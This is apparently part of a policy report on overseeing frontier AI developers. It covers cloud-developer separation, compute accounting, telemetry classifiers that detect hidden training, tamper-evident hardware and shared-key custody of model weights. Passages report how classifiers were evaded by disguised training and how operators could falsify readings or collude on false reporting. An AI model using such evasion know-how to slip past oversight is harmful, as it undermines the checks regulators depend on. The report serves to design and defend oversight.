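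A rule separating AI developers from infrastructure would need to specify how it treats in-house chips. Under Ramzanali's 2026 rule, Google's chips and data centres would go with Google Cloud, and the Gemini team would become a customer. Under his 2025 draft, Google might sell its cloud business but keep enough machines as a private cloud to train Gemini. A law that banned owning chips but allowed long leases could also leave developers with nearly the same control, because a five-year lease like Anthropic's with Broadcom may cover most of a chip's useful life.

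Finally, the law needs a timetable. Sanders would allow 90 days and Ramzanali 12 months. AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, agreed in January 1982 to break itself up and took until January 1984 to finish. AWS advertises more than 350 products, many of which presumably share staff and software with the rest of Amazon. The quickest route is a spin-off, in which a parent company gives its shareholders shares in the new company. Ramzanali thinks shareholders could gain from this, since investors often value a conglomerate at less than the sum of its parts. But both companies would have the same shareholders at first, so the owners of the cloud company would still lose money if the developer got into trouble.

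### Anthropic after Amazon sells

Even if AWS became an independent company and neither it nor Amazon owned any Anthropic shares, Anthropic would still be bound by its ten-year contract with AWS, which includes minimum payments of $110 billion. AWS would also still store copies of the Claude models and sell access to them.

AWS has less reason to stay silent after the sale. Suppose a disclosure would cut Anthropic's share price by 10% and raise the chance that the company collapses by five percentage points. Before the sale, Amazon would have lost about $16 billion on its shares, plus up to $5.5 billion in expected payments (5% of $110 billion). After the sale, only the second loss remains, and it is probably much smaller than $5.5 billion, because AWS could rent the machines to someone else and the payments are revenue rather than profit. In this example, selling the shares removes roughly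 three quarters or more of the motive.

Anthropic's dependence on AWS hardly changes. If AWS gave it worse service, or asked for something in return for better service, Anthropic would still owe the minimum payments and still need AWS's marketplace to reach many of its customers.

Congress could limit these contracts too, for example by capping their length. But data centre builders borrow against long contracts, and lenders would probably charge more if customers could leave after a year or two. A ban on shareholdings wouldn't have this cost, which may be why Ramzanali and Jayapal concentrate on ownership.

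### Objections

The main argument against separation is that the existing partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers work well. Barnett, a law professor, sees them as an efficient division of labour, in which cloud companies supply money and machines and developers supply new ideas. He argues that Microsoft could hardly have kept OpenAI to itself, since OpenAI went on to buy computing from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave and to license its chatbot to Apple. He also counts 648 stakes in AI companies held by 13 large technology firms between July 2019 and December 2025. Most were in makers of applications and tools, markets that he thinks one firm is less likely to dominate.

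This is good evidence that the partnerships were not closed, but weaker evidence against separation, because the companies could still divide the work by contract. Ramzanali and Jayapal would let developers rent computers from cloud companies. The question is whether developers could have got the same computing power without giving up shares.

Barnett thinks some new AI developers could not raise enough money without partnering with cloud companies. A new developer needs billions of dollars before it has a working product. Venture capitalists may not take a risk that large, and a company without revenue can't easily sell shares to the public. He warns that obstructing partnerships would push model development into the big cloud companies, the only firms able to pay for it. This warning applies to a rule that only bans partnerships. A full separation would also stop cloud companies from developing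 models, but it would not replace their money.

Established developers have other ways to raise money, as Anthropic showed when it went public, but new ones would be worse off. Congress could ban suppliers from buying shares in developers but still let them lend, and Ramzanali notes that suppliers have a long history of lending to their customers. But a lender also wants its borrower to survive, so this would restore some of the suppliers' motive to stay silent. Congress could instead exempt developers until they reach a certain size, which would protect new entrants but leave suppliers with shares to sell once those developers outgrow the exemption.

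Separation might also slow the building of data centres and models. A company that designs its own chips can adapt the chip and the model to each other, and it doesn't have to negotiate with another company over who pays for a new data centre. Anthropic's reliance on chips designed by Google and Amazon suggests that separate companies can achieve much of this coordination through contracts, although both suppliers also own shares in Anthropic. A slowdown would trouble Ramzanali less than Barnett, because Ramzanali thinks the industry is building too much. People who want more time to test each new generation of models might not mind a slowdown either.

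American law would not break up foreign competitors such as Alibaba, which sells cloud services in China and develops the Qwen models. If integrated companies do build better models, a split would help these competitors catch up with American developers. Ramzanali answers that an inefficient cloud market already weakens American AI. Jayapal's charter would apply to every AI company that does business in the United States, so foreign companies would have to follow the same rules to sell there, but not elsewhere. The strength of the objection depends on how much integration improves models, which nobody has measured well.

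### What earlier separations did

Advocates of separation rely heavily on precedents, but they cite them mostly to show that governments have separated businesses before, and say much less about the results. Ramzanali (2026), one of these advocates, told senators in *Written Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* that telecommunications history is far from a perfect guide to AI. Economists have measured some of the effects of past separations.

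Evidence from banking complicates the case for separation. Supporters of Glass-Steagall feared that a bank that both lent to companies and sold their securities would pass bad debts to the public. *Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?* (Kroszner and Rajan, 1994) compared securities sold before 1933 by affiliates of commercial banks with similar ones sold by independent investment banks, and found that the affiliates' securities defaulted less often. The paper attributes this to investors knowing about the conflict of interest and discounting for it, which pushed the affiliates towards safer issues. This requires investors to see the conflict and judge the product, and people affected by a dangerous AI model can't judge a cloud company's silence in the same way.

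Ramzanali's IBM example supports a milder remedy than the one he wants. In 1969, under pressure from antitrust suits, IBM began to sell software separately from its machines, and he credits this with creating the modern software industry. But the government sought a full separation for 13 years, then dropped the case and never split IBM, so the benefits he describes came from a change in how IBM sold its products.

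The best evidence on ownership comes from electricity. From the late 1990s, many American states restructured their power markets, and utilities sold almost half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent producers. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) associates deregulation and consolidation with a 10% improvement in the reactors' operating performance, mainly because outages became shorter. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety did not deteriorate after the sales and improved on some measures. But federal inspectors supervised the reactors both before and after the sales, and AI has no comparable supervision.

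California's electricity market shows what can go wrong when regulators discourage long-term contracts as well as common ownership. *Vertical Arrangements, Market Structure, and Competition* (Bushnell, Mansur and Saravia, 2008) simulated three restructured electricity markets. Power companies that had already committed to supply customers at fixed prices gained less by raising the wholesale price. Without such arrangements, prices in the simulations were much higher. Compute markets differ in many ways, but this is a reason to let AI developers sign long-term contracts for computing power even after a split.

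Britain tried functional separation in telecommunications. BT owned the lines into most British homes and competed with the companies that needed to use them. In 2006, under an agreement with the regulator Ofcom, it put the lines in a division called Openreach, which had to serve BT's rivals on the same terms as BT's own retail business. Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven (2015) found in *Unbundling the Incumbent* that letting rivals install their own equipment on BT's lines raised the number of broadband subscribers only in the early years, but went on improving the quality of service. Their results measure the effect of access to the lines, which began before Openreach existed, so they can't show how much the separation contributed.

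The barrier inside BT needed constant attention. In 2016 Ofcom concluded that Openreach still had an incentive to favour its parent. The following year BT agreed to make Openreach a legally separate company with its own board, while keeping ownership. Ofcom also fined BT £42 million in 2017 because Openreach had wrongly reduced the compensation it paid other telecoms companies for late installations. Those companies had lost money and so had reason to complain. If a cloud company kept quiet about a developer's secret training run, its other customers would lose no money and probably wouldn't know about it.

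### Would competition rules help safety oversight?

One clear benefit of a strict separation is that Google's model-building team would have to train in someone else's data centres, so at least one outside company would have records of every large run. How much those records could show is a separate question. Ramzanali's 2026 rule would have this effect, and apparently Jayapal's would too. Ramzanali's 2025 draft might not, because it exempts private clouds.

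Separation would also remove the cloud company's gain from a high share price for the developer. In the earlier bribery example, the company would then consider only the expected penalty for silence, and would report. But that penalty exists only if a law punishes silence, and neither Ramzanali nor Narechania and Sitaraman proposes a duty to report suspicious training runs. Without that duty, a cloud company that owns no shares in the developer has little to gain by reporting and may lose a customer.

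Some competition provisions would make reporting less likely. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report on the training of large AI models. Ramzanali would have Congress keep the identity checks and drop the reporting, citing civil society groups which argued that the reporting rule was unworkable and didn't reflect proven risks. Dropping it would matter little for competition policy, but it would remove one of the few legal duties on cloud companies that could help expose undeclared training runs.

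The same draft would discourage cloud companies from learning much about their customers. It would stop them from using private information about a customer's computing for other business decisions, which is sensible when the cloud company might copy the customer's product. It doesn't forbid reports to a regulator. But the more sensitive information a cloud company gets from monitoring a developer's workloads, the more it would appear to have a "beneficial interest" in the developer, so cautious lawyers would probably advise against closer monitoring.

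Equal-access rules could also make it harder to halt computing for safety reasons. Under Ramzanali's draft, a cloud company could not discriminate among similar customers who want lawful and reasonable service. If the company suspended a job because it suspected the developer of training an undeclared model, the developer could accuse it of discrimination unless the training was illegal. A custodian who withholds computing until a second party agrees would face the same complaint. Congress could solve this with an exception for safety holds, if the exception were narrow enough that cloud companies couldn't use it against customers they disliked.

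None of these competition measures would change who picks or pays the evaluator. A developer could sell all its data centres and still decide which version of a model outsiders test. Jayapal's framework goes further, requiring government tests before release and a chief safety officer who reports to the board. Executives would also have to certify their company's safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. This would apply to cloud company executives only if the final bill counts infrastructure owners as "AI companies".

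## Checking developers' declarations against computing records

Most frontier developers rent at least some of their chips, so other companies already have records of how much computing these developers do. Those records help oversight only if someone compares them with what the developer has declared. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that compute providers should be legally required to make this comparison. They model the duty on banking law, which requires banks to check who their customers are, keep records and act against illicit payments.

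### What a compute provider can see

Heim and colleagues describe four functions for a provider. It could protect the models stored on its machines (security), log who used which chips and for how long (record keeping), check customers' claims against those logs (verification) and cut off customers who break the rules (enforcement). The table summarises their assessment and adds what would happen to each function if the provider and the developer were one firm.

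| Function | What the provider needs | What providers can do now | If one firm is both provider and developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Control of the building, network and basic machine software, plus careful customers | Stop opportunistic thieves, but probably not hackers working for a government | Still works, because the firm wants to protect its own models |
| Record keeping | Customer's identity, chips booked, hours used | Nearly everything, since billing depends on it | The firm under scrutiny holds the only records |
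| Verification | Power use, network traffic and chip activity; for finer questions, the customer's code and data | Probably recognise large training runs and estimate their size | The firm checks its own claims |
| Enforcement | Control of the customer's account | Cut off a customer, but not pick out one forbidden model | The firm has to stop its own project |

Providers already collect most of this data. Their billing systems log which machines a customer has booked and for how many hours, and customers have little or no chance of altering these logs. Providers also measure power use and the traffic between machines to keep the equipment working properly. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers, large and small, and found that they often use such measurements to understand what customers are running.

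Providers don't normally read their customers' code or data, and their contracts limit when they may. So while a provider can estimate that a customer ran a training job of a certain size, it can't tell which data went into the job or whether the developer ran the safety tests it reported.

The records are more useful for detecting a hidden training run. Suppose a developer books 50,000 chips from a cloud provider for three months and declares that it will use them to answer customers' questions. In the procedure that Heim and colleagues sketch, the provider would confirm the customer's identity, record the declaration and run software to check whether the chips' behaviour matched the declared use. If the chips seemed to be training a model, the provider would ask for an explanation, as a bank does about an unusual transfer. To protect trade secrets, the provider could keep the detailed records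 itself and report to the government only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

### Providers with a stake in the developer

That last arrangement leaves a lot to the provider's judgement. A cloud company that owns part of the developer could decide, without lying, that an odd pattern wasn't suspicious enough. Heim and colleagues warn that when the provider and the developer are one firm or close partners, they have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both gain from rapid progress. They suggest extra outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme, licences for providers and, possibly, antitrust limits on the closest partnerships.

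A simpler safeguard would be a law that removes providers' discretion over reporting by requiring them to send the regulator each large customer's monthly chip-hours automatically. Amazon would then have to falsify a number to protect Anthropic, which is riskier than staying quiet because its billing system, its invoices and Anthropic's accounts would all have to match.

This check wouldn't do much about Google, which supplies its own computing. Heim and colleagues would apply the rules to internal computing too, so Google would have to keep the same records as everyone else, but no outsider would hold a second set. The best outside evidence would be physical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 technical mechanisms, notes that large sites already meter their electricity, which gives a coarse estimate of how much computing they do. But climate simulations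 and other heavy computing also use a lot of power, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings alone would raise false alarms.

When a developer uses several suppliers, as Anthropic does through large contracts with seven, none of them can see what it does on the others' machines, so a regulator would have to add up their totals. Rahman (2026) explains in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that newer methods of spreading one training run over many small sites make this more important and more difficult.

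### Reporting duties in force and lapsed

The United States briefly had the beginnings of such a system. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. Companies with computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 modern chips, had to report the clusters' existence and location. The 2024 proposal for cloud companies to report foreign customers' large training runs was meant to carry out this order. The order didn't ask for reports on American customers. American developers would report on themselves, and the order named no way of checking their reports. The Trump administration rescinded the order in January 2025.

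Europe and California still have rules that depend on the size of a training run. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations to disclose information and report incidents, and forbids them to make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

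SB 53 sets penalties of up to $1 million. If a false statement had a 10% chance of being discovered, the expected fine would be at most $100,000, while the developer in the earlier bribery example was hiding something worth $100 million. The fine alone is therefore a weak deterrent, though customers, investors and courts might punish a liar much more severely.

The European and Californian duties fall on developers, who calculate their own computing use. Britain has no computing threshold and relies on developers to voluntarily let the AI Security Institute test their models. According to Ansari, neither the EU, the United States nor Britain has set up an independent technical way to check the figures developers report.

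### One site's account for a month

Compute accounting is the most direct way to check those figures. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a process in which a data centre would keep a register of what its chips did and a checker would confirm the entries. The data centre would then have to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

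Consider a site with 100,000 chips. In 30 days it has 100,000 × 24 × 30 = 72 million chip-hours. The developer using it declares jobs that took 69 million. Suppose that each chip can do 10^15 useful operations a second. The missing 3 million hours, about 4% of the total, would allow

3,000,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations.

This is slightly more than the European threshold and about a tenth of the Californian one. About 4,200 chips running continuously all month would use the same number of hours.

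The accuracy the checker needs depends on the threshold. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 28 million chip-hours, or 39% of the site's total, so even a rough account would rule it out for that month. A run of 10^25 would take 2.8 million chip-hours, or 3.9%. On a site with a million chips, the same run would take only 0.4% of the hours, and broken chips, maintenance and waiting between jobs could easily leave a larger gap. Gaps also add up over time, and 3 million chip-hours unaccounted for every month would be enough for a run of 10^26 operations after a little over nine months.

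Electricity meters can explain some of the gap, because an idle chip draws much less power than a busy one. If the meters show that chips sat idle for 2 million of the missing hours, the other 1 million would allow only 3.6 × 10^24 operations.

The checker also has to examine the hours that the developer did declare. Suppose they break down as follows:

| Use | Chip-hours | Operations possible in a single training run | Possible check |
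|---|---|---|---|
| Answering customers | 40 million | 1.4 × 10^26 | Do the chips behave as if they are serving a model? |
| One large training run | 20 million | 7.2 × 10^25 | Repeat random parts of the run |
| Small experiments | 9 million | 3.2 × 10^25 | Did the machines work separately? |
| Undeclared | 3 million | 1.1 × 10^25 | Were the chips idle? |

The 9 million hours attributed to small experiments deserve more attention than the missing hours, because they would be enough for a run three times the European threshold. The provider can check whether the experiments were small without reading any code, because chips that are training one model exchange a lot of data and the provider's network logs record which machines did so.

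The large training run is harder to check. Suppose the developer declares that it took 5 × 10^25 operations. At 10^15 useful operations a second per chip, that needs about 14 million chip-hours, not 20 million. The extra 6 million might be due to ordinary inefficiency, but that is twice the number of hours missing from the account.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* why no simple formula can show how many chip-hours a declared job should have taken. A chip's useful output ranges from under 1% to about 90% of its theoretical maximum, depending on the job and the equipment. Checkers will accuse honest developers with inefficient software if they assume that every job runs efficiently, and will overlook millions of chip-hours if they assume that jobs run badly. Baker and colleagues would base the estimate on the best results that similar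 jobs have achieved, and would offer technical help to developers who fall short. This is probably fair to developers, but it will always leave a margin of error.

Repeating part of the training is a stronger check. The checker picks a random stretch of training between two saved copies of the model, retrains from the earlier copy with the declared data and code, and sees whether the result matches the later copy. If 5% of the stretches were falsely declared and every one of those failed this test, a checker who repeated 60 random stretches would catch at least one about 95% of the time.

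The match is often inexact because chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so the checker must allow for some noise. Developers can remove this variation, though possibly at significant cost. Google DeepMind, for example, trained the first Gemini on equipment that gives identical results each time. Researchers have done only a few experiments on how well the test resists deliberate cheating. The bigger obstacle is that the checker needs the weights, the data and the code, which are the developer's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest repeating the work in a small data centre that both sides guard. The developer would make sure that no secrets left the building, and the checker would make sure that nobody tampered with the machines. Scher and Thiergart call building such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order".

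### Recognising training without reading the code

The largest entry in the example is the 40 million hours spent answering customers. The checker must check whether the chips were training a model instead, and can do this with workload classification, which uses power readings and other signals to tell what kind of work chips are doing.

The check works because training takes more calculation than use. When a model answers a question, the chips pass data through the network in one direction. In training, they also work backwards through the network to find how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass. Training on a given amount of text therefore takes roughly three times as much energy as processing it.

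Earlier classifiers identified computing jobs with about 95% accuracy when nobody was trying to hide them. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested detection when someone tries to hide the job. They did 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, including training AI systems, using them to answer questions, and unrelated work such as scientific simulation and video processing. Once a second they recorded nine measurements that the chips already report, including power draw, temperature and memory use. These measurements contain no weights, data or code, and collecting them doesn't slow the chips.

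Using 30-second samples, their classifier was right 98.2% of the time about whether a chip was training a model. When they developed it on eight of the nine chip models and tested it on the ninth, it was right more than 99% of the time about undisguised jobs.

The researchers then spent five rounds trying to disguise training and improving the classifier in response. The classifier was right about 92% of the time on average on new types of disguise. It did worst against an opponent who had seen its inner workings, catching between 43% and 87% of the disguised training. After it was trained on examples of those disguises, it detected all of the training hidden that way. This suggests that whoever runs such a classifier should keep its details secret and update it often.

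Even at its headline accuracy, the classifier could wrongly flag many honest customers in daily use. In tests, it recognised 98.9% of training samples but also flagged 3.1% of the others as training. If a provider applied it to 1,000 jobs that customers had declared as something other than training, and 5 of those declarations were false, the classifier would probably flag all 5, along with about 30 honestly declared jobs. The provider could reduce the false alarms by watching each job for days instead of seconds, unless the same honest jobs kept looking like training. It could also raise the threshold for flagging a job, but it would then miss more of the false declarations.

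The tests were also small. None used more than eight chips, while a frontier training run uses tens of thousands. Rahman and Tajdari think that larger jobs are harder to hide, because the chips have to exchange more data, and their results on machines with several chips support this. But nobody has published a test at the scale that regulators care about.

A classifier also can't tell declared training from undeclared training. Frontier developers train models all the time, so a developer could report one training run and hide another, and both would look like training. The classifier is most useful for checking hours that the developer says it spent on something else. Checking the rest of the developer's account requires the network logs and repeated samples.

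### Who controls the measurements

Rahman and Tajdari distinguish two situations. In one, a tenant rents chips and its provider does the checking. The tenant chooses which programs to run but doesn't control the underlying software or hardware, so it can't change the readings the provider collects.

In the other case, a regulator checks the firm that operates the data centre. The firm controls all the software, including the part that reports the measurements, so it could send the regulator false ones. The regulator can therefore rely on the 98.2% accuracy only if the hardware guarantees that the readings are genuine.

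The same classifier could therefore help Microsoft check Anthropic, but it wouldn't by itself help a regulator check Google. The check also depends on the provider's honesty. If a cloud company agreed to cover for its tenant, the two together would control as much as a single owner would, and the regulator would be no better off. Separate ownership makes such an agreement harder to reach, but it doesn't make the readings more trustworthy once the agreement exists.

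Rahman and Tajdari list what the hardware would have to guarantee in the operator's case. The monitoring program must read the measurements from a source that the operator can't alter. The chip must sign them so that nobody can substitute readings from another job. The regulator must be able to confirm that the operator hasn't replaced the monitoring program with a less strict one.

### Six layers of verification

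Since any one of these methods can fail, Baker and colleagues propose combining several. They wrote with treaties between governments in mind, where the party under scrutiny might have a state's resources, but most of the methods would also work for a national regulator. A complete scheme has to establish that:

- the declared jobs happened as declared;
- those jobs followed the rules;
- the known data centres did no other large jobs;
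- nobody has a large hidden data centre.

They identify six "layers", each of which could in principle establish all of this on its own.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep signed records of what they ran | Existing features have flaws, and fixing them may mean replacing the chips |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | The best versions need redesigned equipment |
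| Power meters and other sensors | Sensors measure total use, and the checker repeats samples of declared work | Imprecise, and needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Checkers question employees | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Governments look for violations themselves | Other parties can't easily confirm the findings |

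The first three layers need a lot of engineering. The other three rely mostly on people, so a government could start on them quickly. Baker and colleagues estimate that a scheme is about as strong as its weakest part, since a sensible violator would exploit whatever the checkers cover worst. Perfect power meters in every declared data centre would not reveal an undeclared one, so Baker and colleagues would track chips from the factory onwards.

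The layers reinforce one another only if they don't share a weakness, and the technical ones partly do, because they depend on the developer's cooperation. The developer has to let inspectors install the taps and sensors, and it supplies the declarations that the checkers compare with the readings. A government could make this cooperation a condition of operating large data centres. If it relied on goodwill instead, the developer could obstruct the taps, sensors and declarations all at once.

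The scheme also covers only large amounts of computing, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of advanced chips running for months. Smaller jobs would fall within the margin of error. This protects universities and small companies from intrusive checks, but it would also let a developer run a dangerous model for a few users undetected.

### The comparison with nuclear material

Baker and colleagues adapted their framework from one used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's basic method is nuclear material accountancy, which tracks countries' declared nuclear material as it moves through their facilities. The agency backs up the accounts with inspections, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images.

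Several practices of the International Atomic Energy Agency would transfer well to data centres. Its inspectors read measuring devices on site while the owner watches, so the owner knows what information leaves the building. The owner can also inspect a random sample of the devices for hidden functions. During construction, inspectors check that a plant has no secret rooms or pipes. If a country refuses to cooperate, others may presume that it has broken the rules. A compute law could similarly treat lost or withheld records as a violation, so that a developer would gain nothing by losing them.

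Like uranium, chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and only a few factories make the advanced ones. Missing uranium still exists somewhere, and an inspector who arrives late can at least measure what is left. But an hour of chip time is gone once someone has used it, so if nobody metered it at the time, nobody can measure it afterwards.

Developers need less computing each year to reach a given level of ability, so a 4% gap in the account becomes more worrying over time. Baker and colleagues accept that no scheme could keep a fixed level of ability out of reach indefinitely. They think verification could instead be used to monitor the newest models while other people prepare defences against what those models can do.

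### Tamper-resistant hardware

The IAEA comparison also suggests a realistic standard for the equipment. Ansari argues that hardware for checking AI should be tamper-evident, meaning that it shows when somebody has interfered with it, like a seal on a medicine bottle. Tamper-proof hardware, which would resist any attack, is extremely hard to achieve. Tamper-evident hardware would be enough if inspectors visited regularly and the penalty for a broken seal was severe.

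Some of the necessary features already exist. Nvidia builds a secret key into its H100 data centre chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software carries a valid signature. It can then use the key to sign a report on which software is running, a process called attestation. An outsider who trusts Nvidia can check the signature on the report without entering the data centre.

In principle, a developer could use attestation to prove that it ran a particular safety test on a particular model and got a particular score, while keeping the weights private. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. Proving what happened during an entire training run is much harder. Ansari reports that the security features on Nvidia's chips at the time did not cover jobs running on several chips at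 once, although the company had indicated that a later generation would.

Attestation also requires trusting whoever made the chip. Google designs the chips on which it trains Gemini, so a regulator who relied on the chips' signatures would be relying on Google. Anthropic rents chips designed by Google and Amazon, its two largest corporate shareholders. Selling those shares wouldn't solve the problem if the chip designer still trained models of its own. Baker and colleagues think the checker, instead of the manufacturer, might be able to decide which basic software a chip accepts. Even then, someone would have to confirm that the factory had built the chip as designed.

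The security record isn't reassuring either. Baker and colleagues describe cases in which individual researchers with small budgets defeated protections built by leading companies. In 2024 alone, researchers found 55 weaknesses in the relevant Intel and AMD technologies. Manufacturers can fix some weaknesses with a software update, but others are in the silicon and may require replacing the chips. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

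One way round this is to put a separate security processor next to each chip, inside an enclosure that reacts to tampering. The processor's designers can then concentrate on security without slowing down the main chip. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to chips already in use. The designers Ansari cites are confident some version is feasible, but expect that strong physical security could take several years.

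Ansari rates billing records, power readings and on-site inspections as usable now, along with workload classification where the operator cooperates. Chips that reliably count their own operations still need research. According to one estimate in the survey, the leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, and it would take another four years to become widespread. If the companies started at the end of 2026, regulators could start relying on it between 2032 and the end of 2034.

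## Keeping model weights with someone other than the developer

Computing records can expose a large training run, but by then the developer has the model and can run the weights in its own offices, train them further or publish them. A custodian could prevent some of this by controlling something the developer needs. Proposals range from storing a spare copy in a vault to having nine governments hold keys, and they limit the developer in very different ways.

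### Six powers over one file

Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, distinguish between sampling a model's answers, inspecting its internal workings, fine-tuning it (training it further for some purpose) and modifying it. They want developers and governments to decide who gets each kind of access. Custody also covers what happens to the file containing the weights, so it involves six powers in all.

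| Power | What it allows | The risk if only the developer has it |
|---|---|---|
| Storing | Keeping the file, usually encrypted | It can refuse to give investigators the version it sold |
| Decrypting | Turning the encrypted file into usable numbers | It can do everything below without asking |
| Running | Getting answers from the model | It can use a dangerous model internally |
| Changing | Training the model further | It can remove safeguards after an evaluator has tested them |
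| Copying | Making another usable file | It can keep a version that nobody else knows about |
| Deleting | Destroying the copies | It can destroy evidence |

The ability to decrypt the weights matters most, because anyone who can decrypt them on an ordinary computer can also run, change and copy them. Storing encrypted weights gives little power by itself. The cloud companies that host frontier models today could lose or withhold an encrypted file, but they couldn't use it without the key.

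### Escrow with one trusted party

Businesses that depend on a supplier's software sometimes ask the supplier to leave its source code with an escrow agent, who releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt. A developer could similarly deposit a model's weights with an agent, who would store them offline and release them under conditions listed in a contract, such as a court order. An investigator could then test the model that customers used, even if the developer had deleted it. But the developer would keep its own copy, which it could still run and change as it liked. The deposit would also create a second copy that could be stolen.

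Taking a model away from its developer would restrict the developer much more. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership of American allies that would jointly buy chips and train a frontier model on them. In one version, the partnership would transfer the finished model to a licensed public or private body in a member country, which would sell access to it. The paper notes some similarity to President Eisenhower's idea of an international bank to hold nuclear material. But the licensed body would have all six powers, so someone would have to watch it as closely as people now want to watch developers.

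The trusted party could instead hold only the key to encrypted weights. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this "model locking". Chips would encrypt the weights during training, and researchers could train and test the model on those chips. Deploying it elsewhere would require a key from a regulator, a treaty organisation or a group of safety evaluators. The paper estimates that the necessary research would take one to five years. It also acknowledges that locking wouldn't stop the developer from misusing the model on its own premises.

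### Sharing a key among several holders

A single keyholder can be bribed, pressured or careless. Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir devised in 1979, splits a key into shares so that holders can rebuild it only if a set number of them combine their shares.

Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random number, here 3, and writes

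f(x) = 7 + 3x

using arithmetic modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The shares are

f(1) = 10, f(2) = 13 → 2, f(3) = 16 → 5.

The dealer gives 10, 2 and 5 to the three holders and destroys the original numbers. Two points determine a straight line, so the first two holders can subtract the first share from the second to get the slope, 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. They then subtract the slope from the first share to move from x = 1 to x = 0, which gives 10 − 3 = 7.

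The first holder alone learns nothing about the key from the 10. A key of 0 would fit if the slope were 10, a key of 1 would fit if it were 9, and so on through all eleven possible keys. TU Berlin's *Shamir's Secret Sharing* explains that the same holds for larger groups. To require t holders, the dealer uses a polynomial of degree t − 1. Any t points determine the polynomial, but t − 1 points reveal nothing about the key, however much computing power a thief has. The method is the same for real keys, but the numbers have nearly 80 digits.

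The mathematics doesn't protect the key while it is in one piece. The dealer has the whole key before splitting it, and whoever rebuilds it has the whole key afterwards. If the holders rebuild it for a developer once, the developer can keep it and never ask again. A dishonest holder can also spoil the result by submitting a false share. If the second holder submitted 4 instead of 2, the calculation would give 5, which is the wrong key. More elaborate versions let the other holders detect a false share.

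### How many holders should have to agree

A rule that makes plots harder also makes it more likely that everyone will be locked out. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of joining a plot to unlock a model improperly, and a 5% chance of being unavailable when the group has a good reason to unlock it. If the holders behave independently, the rules compare as follows.

| Holders who must agree | Enough holders join a plot | Too few holders are available |
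|---|---|---|
| The only holder | 5% | 5% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Three of three | 0.01% | 14% |
| Three of five | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Six of nine | 0.0001% | 0.06% |

Splitting a key among several people can lock everyone out. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, a society of professional cryptographers, gave three trustees a share each of the key to its 2025 election, and counting the votes required all three shares. According to *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, one trustee irretrievably lost his share, and the association had to void the election. Slashdot reported that the association then decided to require only two of the three shares. Losing the key to a frontier model would do much more damage than having to repeat an election.

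The table understates the chance of a successful plot if a single event can sway all the holders at once. If there is also a 2% chance that a government order or a corporate takeover brings every holder into the plot, the chance of success rises to 2.7% under two-of-three and 2.0% under three-of-three. Adding more holders would barely lower these figures, so it is better to choose holders with different owners and in different countries.

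The developer shouldn't count as an ordinary holder either. OpenMined's *Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate*, a submission to the Biden administration, gives the example of a company that shares control of its model with a national regulator and an ethics committee. Any two of the three could approve a use, so the company would need to persuade only one of the others. If each independently had a 5% chance of agreeing, the company would succeed almost 10% of the time, compared with 5% if it had to persuade a single outside keyholder. The regulator and the committee could also approve a use over the company's objection, which the company might not accept.

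Two locks on the weights would address both problems. The developer would hold the key to one, and three outsiders would share the key to the other, which any two of them could open together. The developer's chance of getting improper approval would fall to 0.7%, and nobody could use the model without the developer.

A developer might agree to such an arrangement voluntarily. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) suggests that a firm could share control of a model to prove that it complies with a law, since the outside party would know how and when anyone used the model. Records of this use would help a regulator even if the outside party approved every request.

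The most ambitious plan would divide the weights among governments. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches a joint project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. It would have nine founding countries: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Each would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before the weights could be decrypted. Half of the data centres would be on American soil, so this arrangement is meant to stop the United States from taking the model for itself.

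The plan gives the United States 52% of the votes and requires a two-thirds majority for major decisions, so the United States could veto the release of a model. But decrypting the weights would require only two-thirds of the countries, so six of the other eight could do it without the United States. An extra American key may easily fix this. Forethought's author describes the plan as a work in progress that is almost certainly wrong in its details, and includes the shared encryption only if it is technically feasible.

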